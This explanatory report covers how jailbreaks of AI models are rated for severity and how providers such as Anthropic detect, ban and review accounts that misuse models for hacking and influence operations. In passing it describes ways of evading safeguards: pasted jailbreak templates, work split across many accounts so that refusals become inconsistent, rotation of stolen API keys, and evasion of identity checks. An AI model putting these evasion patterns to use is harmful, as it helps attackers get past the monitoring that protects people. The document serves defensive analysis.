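Take a hypothetical template that has been on a prompt-sharing site for years. It works with almost any request about hacking, and using it takes one paste. On an older model the answers contain nothing that an attacker couldn't get from public tools and tutorials. Then a much stronger model comes out, and the same template happens to work on it too:

| | Older model | Stronger model |
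|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | High, but not counted | High |
| Ease of weaponization | High, but not counted | High |
| Discoverability | Full marks, but not counted | Full marks |
| Rating | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The template's wording stays the same throughout the example, and both ends match ratings in Anthropic's own illustrations. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while an attack on a website's database taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0. The conversion script that Gemini wrote for the state-backed group would also rate CJS-0.

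If a public template scores 4 on the other three axes, raising its capability gain from 0 to 1 can take the total from 0 to 13 out of 16. A secret technique that produces expert work against a single vulnerability could score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and discoverability, and perhaps 1 for ease, for an initial total of 5. Scoring the public template higher makes some sense, because thousands of people can paste it tomorrow, and reviewers can raise the secret technique's rating if its output is dangerous enough. But the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain becomes the most important judgement in the system, at least for shared prompts.

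That judgement is hard to make about the unskilled users who rely on shared prompts. Anthropic asks whether the output helps experts "and not only novices", and it measures the gain against tools the attacker could already obtain. The DDoS operator got a program he couldn't have written, but comparable programs probably existed, so a strict reviewer could score his gain as 0. Mitchell describes a looser test that also counts a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. Under that test, the operator gained something.

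### Why the same jailbreak can lose its rating

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component found in a huge amount of Java software, to show that capability gain depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is now famous and attackers can find it with any scanner.

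A rating can therefore fall without anyone fixing anything, such as when a competitor releases a model that gives the same help without a jailbreak. If open-weight models keep catching up, many ratings may soon fall. A provider needs this kind of relative measure to decide what to fix first. But a falling rating doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks, because the danger may have spread to models that nobody monitors.

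By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably have rated CJS-0 if every weaker model could match it. Anthropic published the first version of its criteria in the post that announced Fable 5's return, so it had an interest in a scale that made the incident look minor.

### Who does the grading

The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises this problem and compares it to software vendors maintaining the system that scores their own vulnerabilities. It proposes that a neutral body take over, preferably OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the author has a stake in the proposal and AI companies would still be involved.

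CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and judge the result. It proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond one message, in long conversations or agent tasks. This matters because an agent can act on what it has agreed to do. Like Anthropic's draft, the "unlocks" axis gives a low score to capabilities that people can already get elsewhere. Because an outside group chose this baseline four days before Anthropic published its criteria, it looks reasonable and not just convenient for Anthropic. The case for outside graders rests more on who decides what weaker models can do than on the baseline itself.

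0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of 10, with 40% of the weight on how many companies' models it affects, 30% on its flexibility across subjects and 30% on how dangerous the output is. A template that works on every model tested and in every subject would get 7 points from the first two criteria alone. On Anthropic's scale, the same template would rate CJS-0 if its output offered nothing new.

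Software flaws have had a common severity score, CVSS, for about two decades, but Resilient Cyber warns against copying how people used it. The US government long based repair deadlines on the score, then switched to an approach that considers more of the circumstances, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap because it would give a technique the same rating in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers, unless a reviewer intervened.

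Anthropic was still using the same four axes in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This does not rule out a jailbreak rated CJS-3, and the company gives no ratings for the partial successes that its outside testers reported. One tester, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, the testers got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the capability gain close to zero, but this is the company's judgment of its own model rather than a measurement.

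Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in drafting the scale, but none of them appears to have published a rating with it. OpenAI used its own severity criteria to judge attempts to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra.

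## Finding the account behind the prompt

A severity rating applies to a jailbreak no matter who uses it. To stop a particular person, a provider has to find their account. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other accounts banned for cyber misuse because they didn't know enough about them to analyse them.

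### How the researchers scored the accounts

Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and the work of its threat investigators. The researchers took each one through the same steps:

1. They summarised what the account had done.
2. They matched each method in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use.
3. They gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

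This produced 13,873 matches to 482 different techniques, or about 17 per account. The risk score is a sum of three parts:

$$R = T + V + I$$

$T$ (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. $V$ (up to 35) covers how much the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically. $I$ (up to 30) covers the actual or possible consequences.

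Two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

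In principle, better detection could explain the entire rise in higher-risk people's share of bans. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk people misuse a model in each half of the year, and the provider catches 200 of the low-risk people each time. If it catches 100 of the higher-risk people in the first half and 250 in the second, their share of bans rises from 33% to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

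Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network also rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This is consistent with a real shift towards the later stages of an attack, but investigators who had become better at spotting intrusions would also have banned more of the people carrying them out. The figures are therefore good evidence that Anthropic was banning riskier users, but weaker evidence that its users overall had become riskier.

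Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the 832 accounts pasted a jailbreak template.

### Why novices used almost as many techniques as experts

A wide range of techniques was a poor sign of skill among the banned accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range as a sign of skill because each technique took time to learn.

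This is probably because the model can supply techniques that the user doesn't know. A request for a program that steals passwords and avoids antivirus software covers several entries in the catalogue, and the user may not be able to name any of them.

The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was $r = 0.27$, so it accounts for only about 7% ($r^2$) of the variation in the scores. The correlation between users' skill and the rest of the risk score was similar, at 0.28. However, Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

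Failed attempts at a technique also counted. With a model's help, a novice can try nearly everything an expert does and still do it badly, as seen in Talos's logs.

The number of techniques an account uses doesn't show how much of an attack is automated. The highest-scoring case, a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, received the full 100 points with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude Code carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction.

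### What an account can show

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users. The studio had told those users that everyone on the service was human. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

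A provider that looks at the whole account, or at several linked ones, has more to go on. Providers have confirmed using some of the possible signals, but others are only reasonable guesses:

| Signal | Status |
|---|---|
| Repeated violations of the rules | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Repeated refusals | Inferred |
| The same jailbreak template with changing payloads | Inferred |
| Links to other accounts or known infrastructure | Confirmed by Anthropic and Google |
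| Tips from other companies and researchers | Confirmed by Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the reasons for a ban. For customers who use Claude through their own software, the company ties warnings to the amount of prohibited activity across the whole account. Prompts that Claude refused probably count, since Anthropic warns people about their prompts, but the company doesn't confirm this.

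Detectors can separate a jailbreak template from the request inside it, and Anthropic builds new detections around the "behavioral signatures" of operations it has investigated. A template that one account keeps sending with different requests would be an obvious signature, but no provider has said publicly that it bans people for this pattern.

Waiting for several violations protects honest users from a detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that someone who sends $n$ harmless prompts gets at least $k$ flags is

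$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}f^i(1-f)^{n-i}$$

If a million honest users each send 100 prompts, the false positive rate is 0.1%, and errors are independent, about 95,000 users would get at least one flag, but only about 150 would get three or more. In practice, errors cluster. A security tester or crime novelist who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, because their prompts resemble each other. People whose ordinary work looks suspicious are therefore most at risk of a wrongful ban.

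The initial flags come from many sources. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a user reporting system and a set of classifiers that run at the same time, each detecting a particular kind of harm. Investigators can then look for other accounts that share infrastructure with a flagged one, which is how Anthropic found a second group of accounts in a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents.

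### From a tip to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A small case from Kenya in the September 2026 report went through most of these steps.

One Anthropic investigation began with a tip from OpenAI about repeat abuse on OpenAI's own service. Anthropic found one person using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The instruction to disguise the tweets as public opinion and the repetition across sessions were more suspicious than the request for 50 tweets supporting a minister, which a campaign worker could make honestly.

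The same person had used the template word for word to advertise shops. The template was for writing tweets and wasn't a jailbreak, but a copied jailbreak would also leave fixed text with a changing subject.

Anthropic never learned which person or organisation was behind the account, though it thought the work was plausibly aligned with Kenya's ruling coalition. It could still remove the account and build detections for similar behaviour. The tweets had reached nobody outside a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

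Without OpenAI's tip, Anthropic might have found the account later or not at all. Such tips help because people move between providers or use several at once. The dating studio used another company's model to suggest replies and a third kind of model to edit pictures, so Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies involved.

A second case shows why investigators look for linked accounts. An Iranian user spread work across 16 free accounts and broke it into requests that looked like ordinary web development. The results included a phishing site and malware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions. The company banned the accounts, shared its findings with outside partners and used them to improve its safeguards.

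After the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic also updated its classifiers and internal probes to look for behaviour associated with high risk scores. A user no investigator has noticed may then get a refusal because of what an earlier user did.

Anthropic warns that its September report covers notable cases, not typical misuse. Someone who pastes an old template, gets a refusal and gives up would never appear in such a report. The cases are good evidence of what investigators can piece together, but not of how often a provider catches ordinary users of copied prompts.

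### Millions of bans and tens of thousands of reversals

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026 the numbers were far higher, according to a July update from Anthropic (2026):

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
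| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

These totals cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they give almost no information about jailbreaks or hacking. Bans had not been rising steadily either. Anthropic reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

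It would be easy to divide 1,700 by 1.45 million and conclude that only about 0.1% of the bans in late 2025 were mistakes. But Anthropic reviews a ban on appeal only if the user files one, and more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. Some of those users knew they had broken the rules, while others may have opened a new account or switched to another chatbot. If $W$ is the number of wrongful bans, then

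$$\text{reversals} = W a s + m$$

where $a$ is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, $s$ is the share of their appeals that succeed, and $m$ is the number of justified bans that reviewers reverse by mistake.

These estimates set $m$ to zero for simplicity. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them succeeded, 1,700 reversals would imply 4,250 wrongful bans. If only 5% appealed and half of them succeeded, the same number of reversals would imply 68,000. Anthropic doesn't publish how many wrongly banned users appeal or how many of those appeals succeed. Reviewing a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, would give a better estimate.

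The jump in successful appeals in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Either way, a wrongful ban harms the user more than a wrongful refusal, because they lose the whole service. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and, in most cases, export their data, but according to its help page, replies are taking longer than usual.

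### Stolen keys and new accounts

Account review depends on the account belonging to the person using it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Over a month, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

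If a provider bans an account whose key was stolen, it cuts off the victim. It can cancel the key instead, but the attacker may have others or buy another on the market for stolen access. Attackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Others open new accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expects him to try again. Anthropic also says Alibaba used a pool of accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's own models, then quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

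Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Identity checks can also be evaded. A criminal group described in the same report had used automation to get past them on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The checks still make it harder to get a new account, which should deter someone who only wanted to paste a free prompt more than a group that already deals in stolen identities.

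Even a permanent ban can come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran a local model on local machines, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

### What privacy hides

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or answers. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, but it also removes the history that investigators need.

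One platform used such a service to give virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily, which led Anthropic to investigate and ban the associated accounts. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Classifiers can still block a forbidden request there because they read it as it arrives, but recognizing that 20 permitted requests belong to one dangerous project is much harder.

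Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology help requires some data retention as well as checks on who the users are. That may be right for the most dangerous subjects, but retention can also expose private information, as the September report shows. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Its investigators could therefore see live passwords and internal company documents from people who didn't know they were using an Anthropic model. Sharing information about suspects is also risky, since one provider's mistake could lead others to ban the same person.

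### Models that no provider watches

None of these methods works on a model that people run on their own machines. Talos saw this when a hacker switched to an uncensored model after another model kept refusing the hacker's requests. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

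The developer can still decide what the model learns before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, but kept general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

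Removing knowledge from a model works differently from teaching it to refuse. A jailbreak template can draw out only knowledge the model has, so if the removal were complete, it wouldn't matter which template people pasted.

It was far from complete. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

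| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because much of hacking is general programming skill, which Moonshot had kept. People who download the weights can also modify the model, so a skilled group could train some of the missing material back in.

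The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's open model, which people could already use, but the cuts brought its score below. By that measure Moonshot met its aim, and the release gave attackers little they couldn't have got elsewhere.

The model's size also limits who can run it privately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far too large for a home computer, so most people who copy prompts from a forum would have to use the model through a hosting company, which can see their accounts but may not check them.
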